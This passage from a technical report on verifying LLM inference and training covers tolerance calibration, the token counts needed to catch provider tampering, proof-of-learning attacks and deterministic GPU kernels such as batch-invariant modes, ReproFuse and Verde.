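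TAO's empirical thresholds come from a sample of inputs, so they may flag correct runs when customers send prompts unlike any in the sample. Shi tested a published calibration rule that sets each tolerance to 1.5 times the 95th percentile of the errors in earlier correct runs. When calibrated on ordinary random inputs of one shape, the rule flagged 31% to 41% of later correct runs, which included other shapes and distributions. TAO's thresholds should raise fewer false alarms than this rule because they use maxima and a factor of 3.

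A derived bound can replace the sample at the end of a dispute, when only one operator remains. Numoracle's check typically takes about 80 times as long as the kernel, which would be too slow for a whole model but takes only milliseconds for one operator. Numoracle is less suited to checking whether a provider rounded at exactly the agreed points. Shi tried this with a Liger-Kernel change that added a rounding step to match Hugging Face's version. Small errors before that step could move values across a rounding boundary, so numoracle had to allow for both outcomes, and it accepted the old kernel, which lacked that step, in all 80 runs. A verifier who needs to enforce a precise number format, such as a particular FP8 scheme, may have the same problem.

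## False rejections, missed tampering and the limits of any tolerance

A verifier with a score and a tolerance must also decide how many tokens to check and what to do about a provider that fails. Both decisions depend on how much of the benign noise is random, because random noise averages out as the verifier checks more tokens, but a constant difference between two honest configurations does not.

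### How many tokens a check needs

Suppose honest token scores have a standard deviation s, and tampering raises the mean score of the affected tokens by d. If the provider tampers with a fraction f of its requests, the mean over a large sample rises by f·d. To flag only 1% of honest batches, the verifier has to put the tolerance 2.33 standard deviations of the batch average (s/√n) above the honest mean. To miss only 1% of violations, the tolerance must also lie 2.33 of them below the tampered mean. The two means therefore have to be about 4.65 standard deviations apart, which requires

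n = (4.65·s / (f·d))²

The table applies this to illustrative values of s = 1 and d = 0.1.

| Requests tampered with | Honest batches flagged | Violations missed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1% | 1% | 2,160 |
| all | 0.01% | 1% | 3,650 |
| 10% | 1% | 1% | 216,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 21.6 million |

Cutting false rejections a hundredfold requires only 70% more tokens, but detecting tampering that is ten times rarer requires a hundred times as many, because the formula divides by f².

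The formula roughly matches real measurements. Karvonen and colleagues report that Token-DiFR scores for Llama-3.1-8B have a standard deviation of 0.04 in honest runs and 0.21 with 4-bit weights. The 4-bit weights also raise the mean to 0.04. With unequal standard deviations s₀ and s₁, the formula becomes n = (2.33·(s₀ + s₁)/d)², which gives about 210 tokens. Detecting an FP8 KV cache, with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.08, would take about 780. In the experiments on the two dense models, the verifier needed 100 to 500 tokens to detect 4-bit weights and 1,000 to 5,000 to detect an FP8 KV cache. The 780 estimate may be too low because the published means have only two decimals and because the scores don't follow a bell curve, since nearly all are 0 and a few are large.

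The verifier can find occasional tampering by judging each answer separately, so that honest answers don't dilute the evidence from tampered ones. Suppose the provider tampers with 1% of its answers and alters each of those from start to finish. The verifier checks 600 answers of about 2,400 tokens and sets the tolerance so that 600 honest answers would all pass with 99% probability. A tampered answer then exceeds the tolerance about 76% of the time. The sample contains six tampered answers on average, and the chance that none of them exceeds the tolerance is about 1%. This takes 1.4 million tokens instead of 21.6 million, but it needs either long answers or a more sensitive score, such as Activation-DiFR, that can judge short ones.

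### Honest configurations with different means

Now suppose that the mean scores of the accepted configurations differ by up to b. The verifier has to set the tolerance for the noisiest of them, but a dishonest provider may be running the quietest. Only f·d − b then separates the two means that matter:

n = (4.65·s / (f·d − b))²

With s = 1, d = 0.1 and f = 1, a difference of b = 0.05 raises the requirement from 2,160 tokens to 8,650, and b = 0.09 raises it to 216,000. At b = 0.1, no number of tokens is enough. Above that, checking more tokens makes detection less likely, because the tampered run's average becomes more likely to fall below the tolerance. This is why pooling hurt the test of Qwen3-30B-A3B, where an honest run on an A100 had the same mean score, to two decimal places, as a run with an FP8 KV cache.

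For a given b, the provider can also avoid detection by tampering with fewer requests. If b is 0.05 and d is 0.1, a provider who tampers with fewer than half of its requests stays below the noisiest honest configuration. A separate tolerance for each configuration would remove most of this margin. But the verifier would need evidence of which configuration the provider used, since a dishonest provider would claim the noisiest one.

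An honest provider can be falsely rejected if its configuration is missing from the calibration set. In the next table, the verifier has calibrated on one configuration with s = 1 and flags 1% of that configuration's batches. Another honest provider uses a library version that raises the mean score by 0.06, and a dishonest provider raises it by 0.1.

| Tokens per batch | Tolerance above the calibrated mean | Unmeasured honest provider flagged | Tampering detected |
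|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.233 | 4% | 9% |
| 2,160 | 0.050 | 68% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.023 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With the larger batches, the test detects the tampering and the harmless library version almost equally well. To avoid rejecting the harmless version, a verifier has to stop tightening the tolerance at some point, however many tokens it can check.

### Rare violations and repeated audits

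When violations are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most accusations wrong. If a verifier checks 10,000 honest batches and 10 dishonest ones, with a 1% false positive rate and a 99% detection rate, it flags about 110 batches, and about 100 of those are honest.

If the noise is random, the verifier can fix this by checking more tokens. It could lower the false positive rate to 0.01% for every batch, which would take about 15 million extra tokens in the example above. Or it could re-audit only the 110 flagged batches, using fresh answers from the same providers. That takes about 240,000 tokens and leaves one false alarm and 9.8 real violations.

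If an honest provider uses a library version that the verifier never measured, a second audit does not clear it, because the same numerical difference recurs. The verifier could easily mistake the repeated failure for proof of tampering.

To tell the two explanations apart, the verifier has to change what both audits had in common. It can replay the answers on the provider's type of GPU with the provider's library version. If the score falls to the level usual for honest runs, the configuration explains the mismatch. If it doesn't, the cause may be tampering or another undeclared difference, such as a different date in the prompt.

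### Proof-of-learning

Verifying training involves the same trade-off. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a model's owner save the weights at regular intervals during training, as checkpoints, along with a record of the data used between them. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training steps up to the next, and accepts the interval if the resulting weights lie within a distance δ of the recorded ones. To reduce computation, the verifier repeats only the largest updates from each pass through the data.

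Jia and colleagues set the tolerance δ between two measured distances. The lower one is the largest error when a verifier repeats an honest training interval, and the upper one is the distance between two models trained independently from different starting weights. For a small image classifier, the error after one step was 0.1% of the upper distance. After a full training run with the same starting weights and data order, it was 96%, so an honest repeat ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. PyTorch's deterministic operations reduced the full-run error to 57% but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. A usable tolerance therefore requires short intervals, so the owner has to store many checkpoints.

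The proposal relied on the claim that forging such a record takes at least as much work as honest training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) disputed this within months in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included everyone who wrote the original proposal, confirmed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that forgeries requiring less work can pass.

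Fang and colleagues also analysed the tolerance, δ. It must be large enough to accept the required share of honest steps, but small enough to keep the share of forged steps accepted within the verifier's limit. If the smallest δ that meets the first requirement exceeds the largest that meets the second, no tolerance satisfies both. They could not say how to find the best δ, because the noise depends on the hardware and software. A constant δ can be too loose for some steps, so they suggested making it proportional to the size of the update, which also limits how far the update's direction can deviate. This stopped the attacks known at the time, but they could not prove that it was optimal. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists a version that withstands attack as future work.

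Later schemes changed what the verifier compares. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients, which determine the next update, and uses percentile limits like those of TAO, calibrated on ten GPU types, including one from AMD. In one test, a simulated attacker tried to steer Qwen3-4B towards chosen wrong answers without exceeding the tolerance. The attack never succeeded against the gradient limits. With a limit on the distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning, it succeeded on 0% of targets when the verifier compared results after every step, 31% when it compared every 400 steps, and 100% when it compared every 2,000. Numerical differences between honest runs accumulate over a longer interval, so the limit has to be wider, which gives the attacker more room.

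Longer audits raise the risk of false rejection as well. After calibration on 100 training steps, at most 0.43% of the next 3,000 honest steps exceeded the limits. Su and colleagues then made the limits three times as wide and reused them in other settings. The worst result was 1.1%, when limits from a dataset of maths problems served for one of general instructions. These are rates for single intervals, but one failed interval is enough to reject the provider. If each interval fails independently with probability p, an audit of q intervals rejects an honest provider with probability

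1 − (1 − p)^q

One of the paper's recommended setups checks 25 intervals. If each interval had a 1.1% chance of a false rejection, this setup would reject 24% of honest providers. The paper's calculation of deposits assumes a false rejection rate of 0.5% for a whole audit, which requires a rate of about 0.02% per interval. A test on 1,000 intervals without a false rejection can't confirm a rate that low.

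In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) repeat randomly chosen segments of a training run. If the trainer fabricated a fraction f of the segments, the probability that k random draws all miss them is at most (1 − f)^k. For f = 10%, 29 draws are enough to catch the trainer with 95% probability. This holds only if the draws stay hidden until the trainer has committed to the whole run and every fabricated segment fails the check.

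The second condition depends on the tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues measure the error relative to how far a segment moves the weights, so a segment that the trainer never computed has an error of 1. They set the tolerance to ten times the largest error in the verifier's own reference run. For an image classifier whose GPU operations don't repeat exactly, this gave tolerances from 0.05 to 0.84. In one case the trainer stopped after 35 of a segment's 50 steps. The error was 0.58, but the segment passed because the tolerance was 0.65.

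The same classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of honest runs. At one model size, three honest runs failed because a repeated segment exceeded the tolerance. When the researchers repeated the honest runs with the same seeds but gave the verifier a new reference run, none failed. The calibration was probably at fault. A single unusual reference run can affect every provider that the verifier checks against it.

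*Training Witnesses* (2026) claims that every honest trainer can produce a valid record. A dishonest trainer's chance of doing so depends on how much computation goes into building the record. The history of proof-of-learning and the attacks on TAO's looser bounds suggest that, in any scheme with a tolerance, an adversary can exploit whatever deviation the tolerance allows, and that statistical checks limit this but do not eliminate it.

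### Faults no larger than legal differences

For some kernels, any tolerance wide enough to accept honest results also accepts faulty ones. Two studies by Teng-Ruei Chen show this for models that store both weights and activations as 8-bit integers (INT8). The kernel multiplies the integers and adds the products in a 32-bit integer accumulator. Integer addition doesn't round, so the sum is the same in every order unless it overflows. In the models Chen examined, the longest sum has 12,288 products, and a sum of up to 132,104 cannot overflow because each product is at most 128 × 127 = 16,256. The kernel then multiplies the sum by two scales, one for the token and one for the column of weights, to undo the quantization, and rounds the result to BF16.

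Chen (2026), in *The Integer Alibi*, replaced one INT8 kernel in vLLM with another on an RTX 4090 and left everything else unchanged. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, each kernel reproduced its own results exactly after a restart, but the two gave different answers to all 64 prompts in the largest test. Because the integer sums are exact, the difference must arise in the scaling and rounding. One kernel may multiply the sum by the first scale and then by the second, while another multiplies the two scales first. A decimal example with three significant digits, a sum of 9 and scales of 1.24 and 1.46 shows the effect:

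- 9 × 1.24 = 11.16, which rounds to 11.2, and 11.2 × 1.46 = 16.352, which rounds to 16.4.
- 1.24 × 1.46 = 1.8104, which rounds to 1.81, and 9 × 1.81 = 16.29, which rounds to 16.3.

Both orders are legitimate. When Chen gave the two kernels identical inputs from every linear layer of two Qwen3 models, no output differed by more than one BF16 ULP. A verifier who accepts either kernel therefore has to allow a difference of one ULP.

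*Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (Chen, 2026) tested what this tolerance misses by inserting nine kinds of fault into a reference version of the computation, using inputs recorded from all 196 linear layers of Qwen3-1.7B. Most faults affected one output, 1% of outputs or all of them. Chen tested each fault once with the model's own scales and once with scales that are powers of two. The checks compared the inputs, the integer sums and the final outputs.

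| Fault | Test cases | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Scales rounded to BF16 before use | 1,176 | 0 |
| Extra rounding between the two multiplications | 1,176 | 0 |
| Scales multiplied in the other order | 1,176 | 0 |
| Scale applied inside the sum, which makes it a floating-point sum | 1,176 | 0 |
| Output truncated instead of rounded to nearest | 1,176 | 494 |
| Integer overflow | 392 | 392 |
| Sum too large for FP32 to represent exactly | 392 | 392 |
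| Different inputs for the two kernels | 1,176 | 1,176 |
| No change (control) | 392 | 0 |

The first five faults affect the scaling and rounding stage, and no check caught four of them. In many test cases these five faults changed no output, but when they did, the largest change was exactly one ULP, so faulty results fell within the same range as legitimate ones. A tolerance below one ULP would require equality and reject one of the two legitimate kernels. Mismatched inputs often changed outputs by 68 to 35,571 ULPs.

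Chen predicted which checks would respond to which faults, then changed three of the predictions after a trial on two layers. All three changes made the checks look better, but they don't affect the main finding, because the same faults went undetected under either set of predictions. Chen withdrew an earlier claim that passing these checks shows that two kernels are interchangeable.

The count of four is slightly harsh, since a correct kernel may multiply the scales in the other order. The output check also considered only the largest difference, but a verifier could count how many outputs differ too. In a test with sums of different lengths, the two legitimate INT8 kernels disagreed on only a few outputs per million, whereas truncating every output should change about half of them. This count would probably reveal truncation throughout a layer but miss it in a handful of outputs. It would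 be less useful in FP8, where Chen found that legitimate kernels disagreed on a larger percentage of outputs as the sums got longer.

How much these faults matter depends on what the verifier wants to know. A one-ULP error is weak evidence about whether the provider ran the right model, and it may not make the answers any worse. But swapping the kernels changed every answer, so errors of this size can alter the text. A verifier who must establish exactly which computation produced an answer can't do so with this tolerance.

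### Scales that are powers of two

Chen's remedy is to use scales that are powers of two, which makes the tolerance unnecessary. If the second scale in the decimal example is 10 instead of 1.46, both orders give 112, because multiplying by 10 only moves the decimal point. Multiplying a binary number by a power of two likewise changes only its exponent, except at extremely large or small values. Both orders then give the same FP32 number, which rounds to the same BF16 number, so the verifier can fairly require an exact match.

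The equality check also resolves the undetected faults. Power-of-two scales fit exactly into BF16, so rounding them early has no effect, and an extra rounding between the multiplications becomes harmless too. Truncation still changes the output, and all 494 detections of it in the table came from the equality check. With the model's own scales, no check detected truncation in the 478 cases where it altered outputs.

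If the scales change, the model must be quantized again. Suppose a column of weights has a scale of 0.01, so a weight of 0.5 becomes the integer 50. Rounding the scale to the nearest power of two gives 2⁻⁷, or about 0.0078, and the weight should now become 64. Chen's first study changed the scales but kept the old integers, which would turn this weight into 0.39. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 157%. In the second study, Chen recomputed the integers from the original BF16 weights and traced 99.8% of that increase to the mismatch between the new scales and the old integers. Chen first rebuilt the published INT8 model byte for byte with the same program to make sure that only the scales differed.

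The next table compares the two kernels before and after the change. The answers are greedy and 64 tokens long.

| Model | Identical layers, own scales | Identical layers, powers of two | Identical answers, own scales | Identical answers, powers of two | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8 of 196 | 196 of 196 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | +0.32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 of 252 | 252 of 252 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | −0.28% |
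| Qwen3-14B | not measured | not measured | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | +0.48% |

The apparent improvement at 8B is consistent with noise, but the loss at 14B is probably real, since its 90% confidence interval excludes zero and has an upper end of 0.76%. Rounding every scale up avoids cutting off the largest weights, but it makes the steps between values coarser, and at 1.7B it led to a slightly larger loss (0.54%). Prefill speed at 1.7B changed by between −9.6% and +1.4%, and decode speed by less than 2%, on a machine that Chen shared with other users.

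The evidence covers one model family, one pair of kernels and one type of GPU. The exact integer sums should carry over to other NVIDIA GPUs, but not to all processors, because on some older CPUs the library oneDNN adds pairs of products in a 16-bit intermediate that can saturate. Power-of-two scales affect only the linear layers. Attention and normalisation still use floating-point sums, so a provider and verifier whose kernels add those in different orders can disagree.

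## Kernels that produce the same bits everywhere

Power-of-two scales can make the linear layers of an INT8 model match exactly, but most models still add floating-point numbers throughout. Those sums also need no tolerance if the provider's and verifier's kernels add the same numbers in the same order and round at the same points. Engineers have built kernels that guarantee this to different degrees:

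- Batch-invariant kernels give a request the same bits whatever else the server is processing. The verifier still needs the provider's type of GPU, the same number of GPUs and the same kernels or equivalent ones.
- Some kernels also give the same bits on any number of GPUs, so the verifier can use a smaller machine than the provider.
- Others give the same bits on different types of GPU, such as an A100 and an H100.

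No published system yet offers everything at once. Two of the systems described below produce the same bits across GPU types, but they have been shown to do so only for models that run on a single GPU.

### Batch-invariant kernels

Batch size changes results because libraries add numbers in an order that depends on the number of rows. Thinking Machines therefore rewrote the three operations that sum long lists of numbers so that each uses the same order at every batch size.

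RMSNorm is the easiest operation to make batch-invariant. The kernel always computes a token's sum on a single core, even if a small batch then leaves other cores idle. The lower efficiency is tolerable because a small batch finishes quickly.

For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines compile one kernel configuration and use it for all shapes, without split-K. The tensor-core instruction also has to stay the same, so one built for 256 rows does mostly useless work on a batch of 32. Thinking Machines report losing about 20% of performance compared with cuBLAS. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured a much larger gap on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. On their H100, cuBLAS peaked at 527 trillion operations per second and the batch-invariant kernel at 194, partly because it doesn't use some newer hardware features.

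Attention is harder because its result can also depend on how the server divides up a single request. Suppose a kernel processes tokens in blocks of 32, and a request has 80 tokens in the KV cache and 48 new ones. If the kernel handles cached and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens are new, it needs only four blocks, so it groups the sums differently. Thinking Machines avoids this by writing the new tokens into the cache before attention starts, so the kernel always processes one continuous list. A replay depends on this consistent grouping because the provider decoded the 1,000th token with 999 others in the cache, whereas the verifier processes all 1,000 together.

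Long texts cause another problem. When few requests are running, attention kernels split one request's earlier tokens among several cores, and they usually choose the number of pieces based on how many cores need work. 1,000 tokens might be split into four pieces of 250 on a quiet server but stay whole on a busy one. Thinking Machines instead fixes the piece size. With pieces of 256, the 1,000 tokens always split into 256, 256, 256 and 232.

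To measure the overall slowdown, they sent 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B on one GPU, with answers of about 100 tokens. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with better attention kernels took 42 seconds, 62% longer than ordinary vLLM. They attribute much of the slowdown to attention code that nobody had yet optimised.

### Batch invariance in vLLM, SGLang and DeepSeek-V4

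Both of the main open-source serving programs now have a batch-invariant mode. *Batch Invariance* still describes vLLM's mode as a beta feature. It runs on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel chips, and the tested models include DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. When several GPUs share a model, vLLM adds their partial sums in a fixed order. This doesn't yet work if the data to be added isn't a multiple of 16 bytes, because the server may then switch methods as the batch size changes, but that case doesn't arise with any of the tested models.

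SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a mode built on Thinking Machines' kernels. The mode works with random sampling, the prefix cache and long prompts that the server processes in chunks. Users can choose among six attention implementations, including one for Huawei's Ascend chips.

DeepSeek wrote batch-invariant kernels for both training and serving its own model, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains. It wanted easier debugging and identical results from its training and inference software. Its attention uses two kernels. The first computes a whole sequence on a single core, which is efficient as long as every core has a sequence to work on. When the last few sequences would leave most cores idle, the second spreads each of them over several cores but adds the numbers in the same order as the first. The server can therefore switch between the two kernels without changing any bits of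 the output.

For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own library, DeepGEMM, and stopped using split-K in most places. It reports that its kernels match or beat ordinary split-K in most major cases and calls the overhead of batch-invariant decoding negligible, but it gives no figures for either claim.

### Any number of GPUs

A batch-invariant server can still give different answers when the number of GPUs changes. In *Deterministic Inference Across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training–Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-8B on the AIME'24 problems with one, two, four and eight GPUs. Even with batch-invariant kernels, the four setups gave four different answers to every problem.

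The cause is the last multiplication of each attention and feed-forward block. There, the GPUs divide the K dimension among them, so the number of GPUs determines where each sum is split. In the earlier multiplications, each GPU computes its own set of output elements, so each sum stays on one GPU.

Zhang and colleagues solve this by adding everything in a binary tree. Suppose the products of one output element form eight groups with sums t₁ to t₈. The kernels always compute

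((t₁ + t₂) + (t₃ + t₄)) + ((t₅ + t₆) + (t₇ + t₈))

A single GPU evaluates the whole formula. With two GPUs, each evaluates one of the large brackets, and with four, each evaluates one of the small ones. The network operation that combines their results does the remaining additions in the order of the tree, so all three setups do the same seven additions on the same numbers. With a running total, one GPU would add t₅ to the sum of the first four groups, while two GPUs would start a new sum at t₅.

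Zhang and colleagues built these kernels into vLLM and FSDP, a training system that computes each layer on one GPU. The two programs then produced identical bits when they ran on the same type of GPU.

### LLM-42

Gond and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels make every customer pay for a property that few requests need. In their test of SGLang, a batch of 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the rate fell to 415. Their system, LLM-42, keeps the ordinary kernels and corrects the occasional wrong token afterwards:

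1. The server processes the prompt of a deterministic request without mixing it with arbitrary other prompts, so the first token is reproducible.
2. It decodes the next tokens, typically 32 or 64, in a normal batch with other requests.
3. It runs one forward pass over this window of tokens. The pass always has the same number of tokens, with padding if necessary, so the library always uses the same reduction order.
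4. If the pass yields the same tokens, the server releases them. Otherwise, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the next token from the fixed-shape pass, discards the rest and resumes decoding from there.
5. It overwrites the window's KV cache entries with those from the fixed-shape pass. The entries from fast decoding may differ slightly and could tip a later token.

In most inference kernels, a token's result may change with the batch size, but at a given size it doesn't depend on the token's position in the batch. The method relies on this property, which lets a rollback shift the later windows without affecting the final text.

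Short windows use the GPU poorly, while long ones waste more work after a mismatch. The server recomputed 6.8% of tokens with 32-token windows and 46% with 256-token windows. LLM-42 therefore checks short windows from several requests in a single pass, for example 32-token windows from eight requests. With one deterministic request among 11, it reached 911 tokens per second. In the prototype, each check briefly pauses all other requests, and the server can't reuse a prefix cache between turns of a conversation.

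Because the fixed-shape pass decides every released token, a verifier with the same type of GPU could probably reproduce the text by running passes of the same shape. But LLM-42 saves compute mainly by making only some requests deterministic, which leaves the same loophole in an audit as checking only requests at temperature 0. The verifier would have to require deterministic output for every request, or at least not reveal which requests it will check until they have run.

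### Different types of GPU

The methods above still use tensor cores, and tensor cores of different generations add numbers differently. One way around this is to make the differences so small that they seldom matter, and the other is to remove them.

LayerCast, by Yuan and colleagues, takes the first approach. It stores the weights in BF16 to save memory, converts each matrix to FP32 just before using it, and multiplies with NVIDIA's library. The library still uses a different reduction order on each GPU, but in FP32 the resulting differences rarely change a token. Cooper and colleagues tested LayerCast on an A100, an L40S and an H100 with three models and four benchmarks. In seven of the twelve combinations, all three GPUs produced the same text for every problem. In the other five, the text differed for up to 0.51% of problems.

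Their own system, ReproFuse, fixes the order of every addition in the linear layers. It follows four rules:

1. It uses only ordinary FP32 multiply-add instructions and no tensor cores. The IEEE 754 standard defines the result of such an instruction to the last bit, so it is the same on every GPU that follows the standard.
2. It doesn't autotune. The kernel settings depend only on the shape of the matrices. When Cooper and colleagues let an autotuner choose, it picked the same settings on all three GPUs for only three of nine shapes.
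3. It splits long sums into a number of parts that depends only on K, and a second kernel adds the parts in a fixed order. With atomic additions instead, 50 runs usually gave 50 different results. The fixed order was also slightly faster.
4. For batches of up to 64 rows, the settings don't depend on the number of rows, so the linear layers are batch-invariant during decode.

Cooper and colleagues tested this by giving the three GPUs identical inputs for seven matrix multiplications. These included decode and prefill sizes, weights in BF16 and FP32, and dimensions that don't divide evenly into tiles. ReproFuse's outputs were bit-identical across the GPUs for all seven. With LayerCast and NVIDIA's library, the A100 and L40S outputs differed for all seven, the H100 and L40S outputs for five, and the A100 and H100 outputs for four.

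Whenever two GPUs disagreed, 88% to 99% of the output elements differed, but by at most about five millionths of the output's scale. Cankaya found that only 0.47% differed between two libraries on an H100. The share is probably much higher here because LayerCast keeps its outputs in FP32 instead of rounding them to BF16.

ReproFuse was 1.17 to 1.43 times as fast as LayerCast on the A100 and H100, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as fast on the L40S. LayerCast writes an FP32 copy of each matrix to memory and reads it back, while ReproFuse reads the BF16 weights and converts them inside the kernel, which halves memory traffic.

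However, LayerCast is a slow baseline. Compared with the same kernels in TF32 on tensor cores, the first rule makes multiplications 2.4 times slower at typical decode sizes and 5.6 times slower at prefill sizes. It also removes the H100's main advantage. In decode with 32 requests, the cheaper L40S was at least as fast as the H100 on four of five kinds of layer. The prefill slowdown matters most to a verifier because a replay is a prefill pass.

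ReproFuse leaves attention, position encodings, normalisation and sampling to the standard kernels. Between the A100 and L40S, the logits agreed exactly at 98.4% of positions, but in comparisons with the H100 they agreed exactly at only 9.6%. The differences were tiny, and only the exact tie on the H100 described earlier changed a token. A verifier with a different GPU could therefore expect almost all tokens to match, but would still need a tolerance for logits or activations.

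The fourth rule also holds only up to 64 rows. Above that, ReproFuse switches to its prefill settings, which changes the bits. A verifier who replays a 2,000-token answer in one pass would get slightly different numbers from a provider who decoded it with the same software. Replaying the answer in pieces of at most 64 tokens should restore exact agreement in the linear layers, but it would be slower.

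### Verde and RepOps

If every honest provider computes the same bits, a dispute between two providers becomes easy to settle. In Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, a client gives the same job to at least two providers and compares hashes of their results. If the hashes match, the client accepts the result. If they differ, a referee with little computing power, who may be the client, finds out who is wrong. For a training job, the procedure is as follows:

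1. Both providers send hashes of the model's state at regular intervals. The referee finds the first interval in which the hashes diverge, and the providers repeat that interval with closer checkpoints until a single training step remains. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they rerun less than 6% of the job.
2. For this step, the providers send a hash for every operator, covering its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operator at which the two lists differ.
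3. The referee checks that both providers used the right operator and the right inputs. If only the outputs differ, it runs this one operator itself and rejects the provider whose output is wrong.

Inference works the same way, with a forward pass in place of the training step. The search resembles the one in TAO, but Verde needs no thresholds or committee vote because each operator has exactly one correct output. Running one operator takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the whole model. The client gets the right result if at least one provider is honest, but if all of them collude, they can agree on a wrong one.

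Verde would flag honest providers as cheating if their GPUs rounded differently, so Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps. Its matrix multiplication computes output elements in parallel threads but adds each element's K products one after another. RepOps also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines, and it includes every operator that Llama models need, so it covers the parts that ReproFuse omits.

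The next table shows how much longer RepOps takes than PyTorch with NVIDIA's kernels, with both in FP32.

| Model | GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

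The overhead is highest for small matrices, because adding one product at a time then leaves much of the GPU idle. DistilBERT also uses several operators that the team had not optimised.

Since two providers do the same work, the client pays for about four ordinary FP32 runs of the 8-billion-parameter model. Arun and colleagues compare this with cryptographic proofs that cost at least 10,000 times as much as the computation. Proofs have since become much cheaper, and Verde's advantage over Solberg's proofs is now roughly a factor of ten. Verde's baseline is also FP32, which is slower than the BF16 or FP8 most providers use. RepOps doesn't support those formats yet, nor models spread over several GPUs.

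### Would providers accept the cost?

Providers compete on speed and price, and many have spent years tuning their own kernels. Operators use deterministic modes mainly for debugging and verification, and Gond and colleagues suspect this is because the modes are slow. In their tests on Llama-3.1-8B, SGLang's deterministic mode lowered throughput by 24% to 36%.

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results change mainly because the server chooses among them based on the batch. The batch-invariant modes in vLLM and SGLang avoid this by allowing only one conservative kernel per operation. Detent keeps the fast kernels and fixes the values that determine the choice, of which there are six for Llama-3.1-70B and nine for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Before deployment, it takes 10 to 20 minutes to find the fastest settings for the expected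 traffic, and the server then uses them for every batch.

On four H100s, Detent's typical time per output token was 8% to 11% above that of the ordinary servers. The built-in deterministic modes took 2.4 to 5.7 times as long as Detent, although some of those runs were overloaded and had growing queues. Throughput at full load, which may matter more to a provider, was 5.5% to 6.6% lower than usual with Detent on a maths benchmark, so the provider would need about 6% to 7% more GPUs to serve the same customers.

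Xin and colleagues also compared Detent with LLM-42 on an 8-billion-parameter model. Detent made all requests deterministic. LLM-42's median response time was 15% to 20% longer than Detent's, even when LLM-42 made only 2% of requests deterministic. LLM-42 did slightly better only in offline processing of long documents, when no more than 20% of requests needed deterministic output.

One Detent experiment is in effect a replay check that requires an exact match. Three models each generated 512 answers at temperature 1 with fixed seeds. All the answers repeated bit for bit in different batches, and recomputing the log-probabilities of the finished texts gave exactly the same values. Throughput was 8% to 16% lower than with ordinary SGLang.

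These results depend on matching the settings to the traffic. When Xin and colleagues served long documents with settings tuned for chats, Qwen3-30B-A3B took up to 4.17 times as long per token. The provider can retune, but new settings can change the bits, so it would have to record the settings used for each answer. FP8 servers that pick one scale for all the activations in a batch have the same problem as the INT8 embedding models. They would need either a separate scale for each token or a fixed scale.

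Providers that train models have their own reasons to accept a small slowdown. In one reinforcement-learning run by Xin and colleagues, the ordinary software computed slightly different probabilities during generation and training, and the reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44. When generation and training produced identical bits, the same recipe remained stable. DeepSeek adopted batch-invariant kernels for similar reasons, without any verifier asking for them. The slowdown is therefore a weak objection to batch invariance, but a much stronger one to exact agreement across GPU types, which so far requires giving up tensor cores. Renting the provider's type of GPU would be cheaper for the verifier in most cases.

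A provider with custom kernels may not have to replace or publish them. Two kernels with different code return the same bits if they add in the same order and round at the same points, as DeepSeek's pair of attention kernels does. Yang and colleagues wrote open matrix-multiplication kernels that match NVIDIA's closed library bit for bit on the H100, GB200 and GB300. A provider could disclose only the order and the rounding points, and the verifier could write a simpler, slower kernel that follows them. The provider would have to include details such as the tensor-core instruction and the format of partial sums, and update the description with every new kernel.

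Fixing the order of additions also doesn't have to slow kernels down much. Yang and colleagues changed the compiler for Triton, a language for GPU kernels, so that it always adds in a balanced tree. Of 27 kernels on the GB300 and H100, 19 ran within 10% of their speed without the fixed order, and five ran faster.

Kernels without atomic additions already give the same results when rerun, so Cankaya proposes leaving them as they are. The provider may not need to change anything, but the verifier has to know the provider's hardware, software and batch sizes, and either match or emulate them.

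## Recomputing a provider's exact bits after the fact

A provider can keep its fast kernels if it records enough about each run for a verifier to reproduce every rounding later. An early version of this idea comes from training, where small differences build up over thousands of steps.

### Rounding logs

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a setup in which a company trains a model for a client, and an auditor repeats the training on another type of GPU. Both compute in a more precise format than the client needs, such as FP64 for an FP32 model, and round to FP32 after every layer. The two GPUs' FP64 results differ only in the last bits, so the rounding usually removes the difference.

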